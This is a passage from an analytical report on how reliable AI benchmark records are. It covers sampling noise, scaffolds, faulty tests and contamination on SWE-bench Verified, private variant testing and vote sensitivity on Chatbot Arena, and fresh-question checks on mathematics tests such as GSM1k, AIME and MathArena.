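The false-record formula can be applied to these leads only if we know how often the models disagree. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured this directly in *Coding Agents Have Converged*. Among the top thirty entries, neighbours in the ranking typically disagreed on 61 of the 500 tasks, which gives the lead a standard error of √61/500, or 1.56 points. This is between the 1.41 points in the earlier example and the 1.85 points from Wang's rule of thumb.

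With this standard error, a lead has to be at least about 3.1 points to be statistically significant. Only one of the thirteen records, Zencoder's 4.2-point lead, is large enough. Under a flat prior, the formula gives a 0.4% probability that Zencoder's record is false and a 45% probability that Trae's, a one-task lead, is false. The expected number of false records is the sum of the probabilities for all thirteen, which depends on the prior.

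| Assumption | Expected false records | Share of 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Flat prior | 3.3 | 25% |
| True gains centre on zero, standard deviation 1 point | 4.4 | 34% |
| True gains centre on 1 point, standard deviation 1 point | 1.5 | 11% |
| Flat prior, old leader's score inflated by 0.9 points | 1.5 | 12% |

The seven leads of 0.8 points or less account for about four-fifths of the false records expected under the flat prior. The disagreement of 61 tasks is between neighbours in the final ranking, and successive record holders may have disagreed on more tasks. But even with Wang's 1.85 points, the first row would rise only to 3.6.

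Choosing between the rows is harder. Several records followed the release of a stronger model, which supports the third row. The fourth row assumes that each newcomer made one attempt, but the tasks and tests are public, so developers can run many versions privately and submit the best. That would cancel some or all of the newcomer's advantage. Most entries in 2025 set no record, which is a reason for some scepticism about a new entry. A reasonable middle estimate seems to be that about one record in four was false because of sampling noise, which leaves about ten real improvements in the year.

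Liu and colleagues found no significant difference between any two neighbouring entries among the top thirty. Neighbours there are typically only one task apart, which is closer than most successive record holders were. On the full set of 2,294 tasks, where scores range from 0.2% to 52.6%, 14 of 23 neighbouring pairs differed significantly.

The best systems are hard to separate because they solve nearly the same tasks. All of the top ten solved the same 285 tasks and failed the same 51, so only 164 tasks distinguish them. When Liu and colleagues dropped the tasks on which all of the top twenty had the same result, the range of the top thirty's scores widened from 8.8 points to 18.7, but still no two adjacent systems in the ranking differed significantly. A paired comparison already ignores such tasks, so removing them makes the gaps look bigger without adding evidence. Liu and colleagues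 estimate that it would take about 26,000 tasks of the same kind to make the gap between a typical adjacent pair near the top significant.

### The software around the model

Resampling uses each entry's results as given, so it cannot show how they would change with a different scaffold. Liu and colleagues found nine scaffolds running the same model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The weakest solved 168 tasks and the strongest 317, a difference of 29.8 percentage points. The effect was smaller for the final record: Sonar's agent scored 79.2% with Claude Opus 4.5, while OpenHands had scored 77.6% with the same model eight days earlier. A month before its record, Sonar's agent had scored 74.8% with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

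The scaffold's effect depends on the model, so a developer cannot simply subtract it from a score. The Agentless scaffold did worse than EPAM's with one model and better with another. These comparisons do not isolate the scaffold's effect, because teams choose the scaffold and model together and put different amounts of work into them. Still, they show that an entry can hold a true record as a complete system without containing the best model.

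Liu and colleagues also found five cases in which developers had submitted the same scaffold and model more than once. The scores typically differed by 5.4 points. Much of this difference probably reflects improvements to the scaffold between submissions, so it does not measure run-to-run noise. But the leaderboard rarely records such changes, and fewer than half of its entries have a single usable model label.

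The SWE-bench maintainers respond by running language models in one simple scaffold, mini-SWE-agent, which gives every model a command line and no other tools. They warn that results from the scaffold's first and second versions are not necessarily comparable, since the second changed how models issue commands. Sharing a scaffold makes comparisons fairer but does not remove sampling noise. Xu and colleagues put the correction for this ranking at 1.09 points and place 6 of its 41 models in the top group.

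Developers have also run different sets of tasks. According to its page *SWE-bench Verified*, the research group Epoch AI leaves 16 tasks out of its own evaluations because they do not work reliably on its computers. Some need network access, and others need software versions that conflict with the project's code. Epoch AI also reports that OpenAI used 477 tasks for GPT-5 and Anthropic used 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, though Anthropic later ran all 500. A score of 75% on 477 tasks could correspond to between 71.6% and 76.2% on the full set, depending on how the model would have done on the other 23, and that range is wider than any of the thirteen leads in 2025.

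### Faulty tests and remembered fixes

The 2024 review did not remove all the faulty tasks. OpenAI later had at least six engineers examine each of 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. They found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details that a correct fix did not need. One task was to improve diagrams of Python code, but its tests failed any solution that lacked a function named "get_annotation", a name the problem description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description had left out.

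OpenAI chose these tasks because they were difficult, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 tasks are 16.4% of the 500, and the real share could be higher because nobody audited the other 362 in this way. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI had called the benchmark's error rate "relatively low".

Liu and colleagues argue that faults in the tasks are not the main reason the top systems fail the same ones. Before any of these systems existed, engineers estimated how long each fix would take a person. They expected 14% of the 51 tasks that none of the top ten systems solved to take less than 15 minutes, compared with 49% of the 285 tasks that all ten solved. They expected 33% of the 51 unsolved tasks to take more than an hour. Difficulty seems to explain much of the pattern, though a task can be both difficult and faulty.

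Faulty tasks can change the order of models when some models have seen the answers. If every model failed those tasks, scores would be too low but the order would stay the same. A model that has memorized the original fix can supply a function name that the task doesn't mention, and so pass a test that a better programmer would fail. OpenAI first noticed this in GPT-5.2, which solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In its written reasoning for one of them, the model recalled which version of the software had introduced the required feature. Those 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points, more than any lead in the 2025 sequence, although memorization may not explain all of them.

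To look for contamination elsewhere, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about every task for up to 15 turns. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's ID, reproduced parts of the problem description and the full fix. The test shows that a model has seen a task, but not how much the exposure raised its score.

Liu and colleagues cite another study in which models could name the faulty file from the problem description alone 76% of the time on SWE-bench Verified, but only 53% of the time on unfamiliar projects. They also found no link between a task's age and how often the top ten solved it. That result is weak evidence against contamination, because every task dates from 2023 or earlier and models released in 2025 could have seen all of them.

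Contamination affects some comparisons more than others. Refact's record in June and EPAM's in August both used Claude 4 Sonnet, so any fixes the model had memorized should have helped both about equally. Memorized fixes could skew a comparison between models from different companies, and they could also inflate the long-run trend, since newer models may have seen more discussion of the tasks.

### Where the benchmark stands in late 2026

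OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026 and asked other developers to do the same, but many kept reporting them. When Liu and colleagues downloaded the official leaderboard's task-by-task results on July 30, 2026, the top score was still 79.2% and every entry dated from 2025 or earlier.

By the time the official record was set in December 2025, companies were announcing higher scores themselves. There's AI For That's *SWE-bench Verified*, which collects such scores, lists Claude Opus 4.5 at 80.9% in November 2025. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro followed in February 2026 with 80.8% and 80.6%. Differences of one or two tasks, from companies using their own scaffolds, are almost no evidence of which model is best. Claude Opus 4.7 then reached 87.6% in April, and LLM Stats' *SWE-Bench Verified* now ranks Claude Fable 5 first with 95.0%.

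The jump from 87.6% to 95.0% is about four standard errors even without a paired comparison, so sampling noise cannot account for it. But a model that scores 95% fails only 25 tasks. If the tests have not changed since OpenAI's audit, it must have passed at least 57 of the 82 that the engineers judged extremely difficult or impossible to pass. It may have guessed what those tests require or memorized it in training, and the total score cannot be used to tell which.

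OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement after finding fewer and milder signs of contamination there. It later reported that the best score on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and it has since examined the benchmark for similar problems. At a score of 80%, the standard error on 731 tasks is 1.5 points, only slightly less than on SWE-bench Verified, so narrow records will be almost as hard to trust.

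The official SWE-bench site now shows the common-scaffold results by default and marks the runs that its team performed or checked. Its maintainers have also released the benchmarks CodeClash, in which models write programs to pursue a goal instead of completing a set task, and ProgramBench, in which models build whole programs from scratch.

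## Chatbot Arena: private testing before publication

Developers can privately test many versions on SWE-bench Verified and submit the best, and outsiders cannot count the versions that were not submitted. Researchers were able to count some of the hidden attempts on Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks language models by popular vote. The site was later renamed LMArena and has been called Arena since January 2026.

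### From votes to ratings

*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes how voting works on Chatbot Arena. A visitor writes a prompt and gets answers from two models, which the site picks and labels only as A and B. The visitor votes for A, B, a tie or "both are bad", and then learns the models' names. There is no answer key, so a model's true average here is the rating it would get from an unlimited number of votes.

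Arena turns votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method for paired contests that resembles the Elo system in chess. If two models have ratings R₁ and R₂, the first should win with probability

1/(1 + 10^((R₂ − R₁)/400))

A 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning, while a 10-point lead means winning about 51.4% of the time. The site chooses the ratings that make the actual votes most likely, counting a tie as half a win for each model. This method accounts for each opponent's strength, so two models can be compared even if they have never been matched against each other.

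Each rating has a 95% confidence interval. If a model has n votes against evenly matched opponents and no ties, the standard error is roughly 347/√n points, or 11 points after 1,000 votes and 6.3 after 3,000. Since November 2025, Arena has also shown each model's "rank spread", the best and worst ranks consistent with all the models' intervals.

These errors are large compared with the gaps near the top. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first-ranked model was expected to beat the twentieth only 58% of the time, which corresponds to a lead of about 56 rating points, or an average of about 3 points per place.

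### Counting the private variants

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) combined several Arena datasets covering two million votes and 243 models. Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the site. To find unreleased models, they collected about 5,800 random match-ups between January and March 2025 and asked each anonymous model who had made it.

Singh and colleagues attributed 27 private variants to Meta and 10 to Google. Another 16 on the site's vision leaderboard brought Meta's total to 43. The counts are approximate because models sometimes name the wrong maker, and Meta's was probably higher than usual because it was about to release Llama 4. Companies did not have to publish the variants' scores, and the researchers could not see them.

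They also point to how quickly the lead changed hands. A Google model took first place on November 14, 2024, an OpenAI model took it on November 20, and a different Google model took it back the next day. Google could hardly have developed a new model in that week, so it had probably been testing several at once.

Access to votes and prompts was uneven too. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google's models received 19.2% of the data and OpenAI's 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models (those anyone can download) together received 29.7%. On their busiest days, single models from Google and OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of match-ups, compared with 3.3% for the startup Reka. The site had almost entirely stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, although it listed only 47 as retired. A retired model keeps its old results while the mix of prompts changes, and in a small simulation this reordered the remaining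 models.

Developers can learn from the prompts they receive, because some of them recur. About 7% of the prompts Cohere received in December 2024 appeared again word for word in January. Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small model with different shares of Arena data. On Arena-Hard, a fixed set of 500 Arena prompts graded by an AI judge, the version without Arena data won 23.5% of its comparisons with a Llama model, and the version with 70% Arena data won 49.9%. Scores on the exam benchmark MMLU fell from 66.5% to 65.9%. A model trained this way may hold a genuine record on Arena, since it is better at what Arena's users ask, but the record is weak evidence of how well it handles other uses.

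### The best of N equal variants

Suppose a company tests N equally good variants and publishes the one with the highest rating. If the rating errors are independent and normally distributed, the expected gain is the average maximum of N draws from that distribution. If the errors have correlation ρ, the part they share shifts every rating equally and doesn't affect which variant ranks highest, so the expected gain is multiplied by √(1 − ρ).

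| Variants tested | Gain in standard errors, independent | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.9 | Points after 1,000 votes each, independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.27 | 9 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.09 | 0.49 | 17 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 1.41 | 0.63 | 22 |

Variants of one model make correlated errors on a fixed test, but on Arena each variant gets different prompts and voters. The errors should therefore be close to independent, and the last column is a fair estimate. At 3 points per place, 22 points is about seven places.

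Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model to the real Chatbot Arena site. The copies received ratings of 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them. Each rating had a margin of error of about 21 points either way, so a 17-point gap is unremarkable. Publishing the higher-rated of two such copies gains only about 6 points on average.

*How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) calculates how many hidden variants a company can try on a fixed test before its published lead is no longer statistically significant. Across a range of plausible correlations between the variants' scores, a company that tried 27 variants needs the same lead for significance as one that made 5 to 19 independent attempts. The right correlation is hard to determine even with full data. In one family of models that Yang and Chen trained,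 it was 0.90 when all questions were pooled but 0.46 for the score that decided the ranking, because a small mathematics test contributed most of that score's noise.

They then checked 394 leads between neighbouring models from different developers on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a ranking based on fixed tests. Only three were significant even assuming nobody had tried any hidden variants, so hidden variants matter mostly for those three. One was the top model's lead of 2.61 standard errors. With 27 hidden variants, it would remain significant only if every pair of them had a correlation of at least 0.69, or 0.85 after allowing for uncertainty in the other inputs.

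### Choosing among unequal variants

In practice, variants are rarely equal, and a company that tests several may find one that is better. Suppose the true ratings of 27 variants have a standard deviation of 15 points, and each variant gets 1,000 votes. The winner's rating will be about 37 points above the average of all 27, of which 24 reflect a real difference and 13 are luck. With 3,000 votes each, the winner's lead over the average is about 33 points, of which 28 are real.

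When a company tests several variants and publishes the best score, only the part of the gain that comes from luck can make a record false. The part that comes from real differences between the variants still gives the company an advantage over one that can test only a single variant, and Singh and colleagues show in a simulation that a weaker family of models can outrank a stronger one this way. But users do get a better model if the company releases the variant it tested.

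A second experiment on the site suggests that the real part can be large. Singh and colleagues submitted two versions of a larger Cohere model that had both done well in internal tests. The versions scored 1,097 and 1,059, a gap of about 2.2 standard errors, with nine models ranked between them.

The paper's simulations of the gain are less informative. It reports gains of about 100 points from testing 10 variants and about 50 points from testing 20, which cannot both describe the same setup. Even the lower figure implies that the variants' ratings had a standard deviation of about 27 points. Noise in the votes would be that large only if each variant had fewer than 200 votes, so most of the simulated gain probably reflects assumed differences in quality between the variants.

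### The operators' reply

The site's operators made this objection in LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, where they argued that the 100-point figure came from a spread the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. In their simulation, starting from real Arena data, the gain was about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. The approximation used above gives 14 points for that case, so their figure is plausible for equal variants. A technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, adds that finding the best of several unequal variants is part of a benchmark's purpose.

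The operators also argued that the bias soon disappears because the site keeps collecting new votes. The bias does fade in the long run, but how quickly depends on how the votes are combined. If a company chose a variant whose rating was 22 points too high by chance after 1,000 private votes, adding 2,000 new votes would still leave the rating about 7 points too high. The bias disappears at once only if the private votes are discarded. Previously, the site listed a privately tested model once it had received 2,000 votes since the start of testing. A rating announced on launch day could therefore be based on the same votes that had led the company to choose the model.

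On the remaining points, the two sides are often closer than they sound:

- **Secrecy.** LMArena said that its policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024. But it also promised to add an explicit statement that companies may test multiple variants, so the earlier text was evidently less clear on the point Singh and colleagues raised.
- **Favouritism.** The operators said that any developer could test as many variants as the site had room for, and that larger companies submit more because they build more. They had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI.
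- **Identical copies.** They objected that the two ratings had overlapping confidence intervals and were no evidence of a difference. This is correct, but a company can still publish the higher one.
- **Open models.** They put the share of open models at 40.9%, not 8.8%. The lower figure covers only fully open-source models. Adding the open-weight models in Singh and colleagues' own data gives 38.6%.
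- **Training on Arena data.** They pointed out that the experiment used Arena-Hard and its AI judge, not votes on the site.
- **Sampling.** They said that they show the best models more often to improve the experience for users, whichever company made them.

They also promised to mark retired models clearly and, if a company had tested more than ten variants in parallel, to label the released model's score "provisional" until it had 2,000 fresh votes.

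### How few votes can change the leader

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change which model ranked first. They used a fast approximation to find votes that might have this effect, then removed them and recalculated the ratings exactly. The method can miss a smaller set that would also change the leader.

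| Ranking | Votes or games | Removed to change the leader | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 57,477 | 2 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | 109,892 | 17 | 0.02% |
| Vision Arena | 29,845 | 28 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena (building websites) | 10,501 | 18 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | 24,469 | 61 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench, human judges | 3,355 | 92 | 2.7% |

In the two votes on Chatbot Arena, the second-placed model lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Upsets like these have the most influence because a model's rating depends on how far its results differ from what the ratings predict.

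The result is less alarming than it seems. Huang and colleagues deliberately removed the most damaging votes, and the top two models were both versions of OpenAI's GPT-4, so they may have been nearly equal. The test mainly measures how close the leaders are, which a confidence interval would also show. MT-bench looks far more stable. Huang and colleagues suggest this is because of its expert judges and carefully written questions, but it compares only six models, so its leaders may have been further apart.

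Close ratings make cheating easier. Huang and colleagues cite a study in which a few hundred false votes among 1.7 million real ones significantly changed the top of the ranking.

### The rules at the end of 2026

Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still allows companies to test several variants privately and publish only one. The site collects at least 1,000 votes on an unreleased model, shares the results privately with the company and removes the model. If the company later releases the model, Arena marks its score "preliminary" until it has enough fresh votes. The policy does not specify how many votes are enough or whether the private votes still count. Companies that announce a model through early access on Arena must confirm in writing that the public release will be identical.

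Arena now keeps a public list of retired models, but it has not adopted the two main proposals in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. Singh and colleagues proposed permanently publishing every private score and limiting each company's private variants, for example to three at a time. Both sides have a commercial interest in the outcome. Arena supports itself by selling evaluations to customers including AI developers, according to its *FAQ*, and investors valued the business at $1.7 billion in January 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI evaluation startup LMArena raises $150M at $1.7B valuation* (2026).

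Ending private testing would not remove the incentive to make many attempts. Hays and colleagues used ratings from January 1, 2026 to simulate what would happen if companies publicly entered identical copies of a model. In some cases, adding one copy put the better-placed of the two at least seven places higher than the original ranked alone. They propose that each company rank its own models in advance, and that no model be allowed to score higher than one its maker ranked above it. A company with two identical copies would then have to choose which to rank first before the votes came in, so the second copy would give it no extra chance of a lucky high score. The rule can hold back a good model if its company ranks it too low, so in one version the company's ranking no longer applies once the votes clearly separate the models.

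No one appears to have published a count of private variants since March 2025, and the scores of the 27 that Meta tested remain unknown. Without this data, nobody can calculate what share of Arena's records were false. The best available estimate is that heavy private testing adds roughly 10 to 20 points to a launch-day rating when the variants are equally strong and have 1,000 to 3,000 votes each. That is enough to move a model several places near the top.

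## Mathematics tests for language models: small exams and fresh questions

Visitors to Arena bring new prompts every day, but most mathematics tests for language models are fixed lists of questions that anyone can download, which makes both tuning and contamination possible. To measure these effects, researchers have tested old models on new questions, as Recht and colleagues did for image recognition, and found that some of the record scores did not hold up.

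### A school-level test rebuilt

GSM8K, which OpenAI published in 2021, contains about 8,500 word problems that need only basic arithmetic. In one, a man writes a three-page letter to each of two friends twice a week, and the model has to work out how many pages he writes in a year. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) introduced GSM1k, a private set of 1,205 new problems of the same kind.

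The researchers tried to make the two sets equally hard. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems and wrote a new one that took the same number of steps. Other people then solved it without seeing the intended answer, and the researchers discarded the problem if the answers differed. Of 2,108 problems, 1,375 passed every check. The researchers then removed 170 of these to match the size of the answers to GSM8K's, because large numbers are harder for models.

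When 19 people tried to pick the one new problem out of five, they succeeded 21.8% of the time, hardly better than the 20% expected from guessing. Another 14 people solved an average of 4.07 old problems in 15 minutes and 4.36 new ones, but a sample this small could easily fail to show a 10% difference in difficulty. Many models, both weak and strong, also scored about the same on the two sets, which is stronger evidence that the sets are similarly difficult.

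Other models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems. For a model that scores 80%, the standard error of the difference is about 1.6 points, so noise could explain a drop of 2 points but not a drop of 8. The pattern within model families is therefore better evidence than any single result. Almost every model in the Phi and Mistral families scored lower on the new problems. The GPT, Claude and Gemini models showed little or no drop, and some Claude models did slightly better. Zhang and colleagues also tested several lesser-known models near the top of the Open LLM Leaderboard, and many did substantially worse on GSM1k.

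These uneven drops are the main difference from the rebuilt vision tests, where the neural networks all lost similar amounts on ImageNet and mostly kept their order. Two language models that tied on GSM8K could be 8 points apart on new problems, so a lead of a few points on GSM8K could be false. The models whose scores dropped had still learned a good deal of arithmetic. Phi-2 lost 6 points but solved over half of the new problems, about as many as a Llama 2 model more than 25 times its size.

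Zhang and colleagues then looked for signs of memorisation by measuring the probability each model assigned to the GSM8K test questions, since a model usually assigns a higher probability to text it has seen in training. Models that assigned the questions higher probabilities tended to drop more, with a rank correlation of 0.36. The paper's abstract gives 0.36 as the squared correlation, which would mean a much stronger link, but the detailed analysis reports it as the correlation. Squaring it gives 0.13, so memorisation measured this way accounts for only a small part of the differences between models.

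There were also clear exceptions. Two versions of Mistral's Mixtral-8x22B assigned the GSM8K questions the lowest and highest probabilities of any model, yet their scores dropped by similar amounts. One of the models with the largest drops did not assign the questions especially high probabilities. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers may have collected training data that resembled GSM8K, or kept whichever version of a model scored best on it.

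In *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks*, Hasan, Babar and colleagues (2025) deliberately trained tiny models on the public test questions of nine benchmarks, including GSM8K, to show how far memorisation can raise scores. One model with 23 million parameters scored 98.6% on GSM8K, ahead of the best real model's 95.6%. It scored zero on a tenth benchmark that it had not seen.

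The GSM1k results are now outdated because they cover models from 2024 and earlier, and the best of those already scored over 95% on GSM8K. Later checks use harder questions.

### New contests every year

Student mathematics contests supply new questions that their organisers have already checked for originality. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) ran language models on such contests within hours or days of each one, before developers had time to train on the questions. The best-known contest is the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), which has 30 questions a year. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so grading is automatic.

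Balunovic and colleagues used the 2025 exam to check scores on the 2024 one, which had been online for a year. To allow for differences in difficulty, they assumed that a model should match the same percentile of human contestants in both years. Many models scored 10 to 20 points higher on the 2024 exam than this assumption predicts, and one, QwQ-Preview-32B, scored about 40 points higher. The excess was much smaller on the Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT), a less prominent contest whose problems are less likely to be in developers' training data.

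This is good evidence of contamination in QwQ, but weaker evidence of it in the other models. For a model that solves 80% of the questions, the difference between two 30-question exams has a standard error of about 10 points. Finding the same excess in many models adds little evidence, because they were all tested on the same two exams, and the 2024 questions may have suited language models better than they suited people.

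Evidence from contests that require written proofs is mixed. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about one point higher, on a seven-point scale, on problems from before its training cutoff than on later ones. The difference was less than half a point for OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1. *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025) separated famous olympiads from lesser-known contests, such as the Swiss and Bulgarian ones, and concluded that any effect of contamination was probably small.

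A new contest can also include questions that aren't new. Balunovic and colleagues found similar versions of 8 of the 30 AIME 2025 questions online, mostly easy ones. Questions also stop being fresh once the next generation of models arrives. The four models below all came out after the 2025 contests they were tested on. BRUMO and CMIMC are contests run at Brown and Carnegie Mellon universities.

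| Model | AIME | HMMT | BRUMO | CMIMC | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.0% | 88.3% | 91.7% | 90.0% | 91.3% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 90.8% | 91.7% | 94.2% | 85.6% | 90.6% |
| Grok 4 | 90.8% | 92.5% | 95.0% | 83.1% | 90.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 91.7% | 90.0% | 95.8% | 75.6% | 88.3% |

Three different models came first in the four contests. The broad ranking was much more stable, with rank correlations above 0.8 between AIME, HMMT and CMIMC.

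### What 30 questions can show

Each AIME question is worth 3.3 percentage points. Suppose two models each take the exam once, and there are six questions that exactly one of them gets right. If the models are equally good, one will lead by at least two questions, or 6.7 points, about 69% of the time. The difference would be statistically significant only if the same model got all six right, a lead of 20 points.

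Scores on a test this short also vary widely between runs. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) tested nine small open models 20 times each, changing only the random seed, the number that determines a model's random choices. They report a standard deviation of 5 to 15 points between runs. But in their main results for AIME 2024, most standard deviations are between 3 and 7 points, so the larger figures may be the gap between the best and worst runs.

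Changing the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, moved scores by up to 15 points. Changing a related setting that excludes unlikely words moved them by up to 8. Scores also seemed to depend on the computer. One model's average score on AIME 2024 differed by up to 8 points across five computing clusters, and another's by 6. Part of that difference is probably noise from the random seeds that remains after averaging. If single runs have a standard deviation of 6 points, five averages of ten runs each will typically span more than 4 points by chance.

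Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend averaging at least ten runs, but the exam still has only 30 questions. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation* (2026) therefore treats each problem, rather than each attempt, as one unit of evidence, even though it reports 50 attempts per problem.

MathArena gives GPT-5's average in the table a margin of 2.4 points either way, calculated as if four attempts at each of 130 problems were 520 independent answers. If the model always succeeded or always failed on a given problem, the correct margin would be 4.9 points. The correct margin is somewhere between these two, and both are larger than GPT-5's 0.7-point lead over Grok 4 Fast.

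### Which reported gains survived

In early 2025 many research groups announced that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, had improved small models' mathematics. Some groups had tested their models with a single run, while others had averaged the scores from 64 runs. Hochlehnert and colleagues retested the models on the same software and hardware, with the best settings for each model and ten runs per AIME exam.

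Ten of the models started from one of two versions of R1-Distill, which the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained on the output of its larger R1 model. Of these, only DeepScaleR improved robustly across several tests. Two of the others were trained mainly to give shorter answers, so nobody would expect them to score higher. The table shows the other seven models based on the smaller version of R1-Distill.

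| Model | AIME 2024 | Gain (points) | AIME 2025 | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B (starting point) | 28.7% | | 22.3% | |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9% | 0.2 | 21.3% | −1.0 |
| Open-RS2 | 31.3% | 2.6 | 22.7% | 0.4 |
| Open-RS3 | 29.7% | 1.0 | 24.7% | 2.4 |
| II-Thought | 32.0% | 3.3 | 24.0% | 1.7 |
| STILL-3 | 34.7% | 6.0 | 24.0% | 1.7 |
| FastCuRL | 36.3% | 7.6 | 27.0% | 4.7 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0% | 8.3 | 30.3% | 8.0 |

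The Open-RS developers reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several tests, but none of their three models was significantly better than R1-Distill in the retest. The gains disappeared on the same questions when the testing was more careful, so they did not depend on the models having memorised the exam.

Hochlehnert and colleagues also concluded that II-Thought and FastCuRL had overfitted to AIME 2024, because their gains did not carry over significantly to AIME 2025. This evidence is weak. FastCuRL's gain shrank by 2.9 points between the two exams, which is about one standard error even when only run-to-run noise is counted.

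The case for overfitting is stronger for models that started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba. After reinforcement learning, one of them, LIMR, scored 30.7% on AIME 2024, up from the original model's 20.7%, but it scored 7.8% on AIME 2025, slightly below the original's 8.7%. Another, Oat-Zero, gained 7.3 points on the 2024 exam and 0.1 on the 2025 exam. *Seirênes* (2026) points out that contamination is possible because the 2024 questions may overlap with public collections of contest problems that researchers use for training.

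Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate worked solutions, gave gains that lasted. s1.1, which is the same size as LIMR and from the same Qwen2.5 family, scored 19.0% on AIME 2024, well behind LIMR, but 21.0% on AIME 2025, well ahead of it. Overfitting may not be the only reason for the reversal. The 2025 exam was harder, and LIMR could write at most 4,096 tokens per answer, compared with 32,768 for s1.1, so LIMR may have run out of tokens on long solutions.

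Supervised fine-tuning did not always lead to general improvement. OpenThinker2 beat its predecessor, OpenThinker, by 22.5 points on AIME 2024 and 15 on AIME 2025. But it scored 4 to 9 points lower than OpenThinker on three tests that its developers had left out of their announcement.

### Practising for the style of a test

Fresh questions can show whether a model was fitted to particular questions, but not whether it was trained for that kind of question. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) call this "training on the test task" in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. A developer might add thousands of school-level word problems to the training data, or choose the data mixture that gives the best benchmark scores. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues don't regard this as cheating, but argue that it makes comparisons between models misleading.

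They tested 56 models and compared those trained before November 2023 with those trained later, when developers had begun to describe such practices openly. They modelled a model's accuracy A as

A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

where C is the computing power used in training, c is the point at which scores start to rise above chance, α is how fast they then rise, and r is the accuracy of random guessing. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' advantage at equal computing power. It was 19 points on GSM8K and 7 on MMLU.

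Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then trained every model further on the same data, about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K and 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU. As the older models caught up, the newer models' advantage fell to about half a point on both tests and was no longer significant. This suggests that the newer models had already received much of this training.

Memorised questions could also have given the newer models an advantage, so the researchers changed the format of two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, while keeping the questions. These benchmarks are usually scored by checking which answer a model assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question, and newer models had no significant advantage in that format. When the researchers listed the options and asked the models to choose one, as on MMLU, the newer models led by 11 to 12 points. Memorising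 the questions would probably have helped in both formats, so the newer models seem to have become better at the multiple-choice format.

A test like GSM1k cannot detect this kind of practice, because its writers matched the style of the original. A model that has practised on hundreds of thousands of similar problems will do better on both the old and the new questions, so its score won't drop on the new ones. The good GSM1k results for GPT, Claude and Gemini are evidence against memorisation, but they don't show how much of those models' scores came from practice.

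A record that comes from training on similar problems can be true, but like one that comes from training on Arena data, it is weak evidence about other abilities. Giving all the models similar training before comparing them is a remedy, but if newer models are better because their developers found better training data, it will hide a real improvement.

### Records on today's tests

AIME can no longer distinguish between the best models. LLM Stats' *AIME 2025* lists OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro at 100%, so no model can beat the record on that exam. A new exam each year doesn't help much. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a later paper on MathArena, reports that GPT-5.5 scored 97% on both AIME 2026 and the February 2026 HMMT, and concludes that these contests are no longer useful for comparing leading models.

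When scores are very high, the ranking depends on very few questions. Epoch AI sorted contest problems by difficulty and found that several models scored above 95% on the easier ones. Only four AIME problems had the highest difficulty rating for that exam, and GPT-5 solved those 69% of the time, the best result of any model. It solved each one at least once in four attempts, so its failures were partly due to chance.

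MathArena has therefore added harder tests, but most are small. Its Apex test has 12 problems from 2025 contests that none of the leading models could solve in August 2025. The best score is now 80%. Luck could explain some of the rise, because a problem that every model happened to fail may be easier than it looked, but it is unlikely to explain most of it.

Other tests use results from new research papers. On ArXivMath, which has 103 questions with short answers, GPT-5.5 scored 74.1% and GPT-5.4 scored 67.0%. If the two models disagreed on 20% of the questions, that lead would be only about 1.6 standard errors. For BrokenArXiv, researchers alter 87 published results to make them false, then ask models to prove them. A model passes if it does not claim to have a proof. GPT-5.5 passed 71.7% of the time and the next-best model 37.7%, a lead far too large to be noise.

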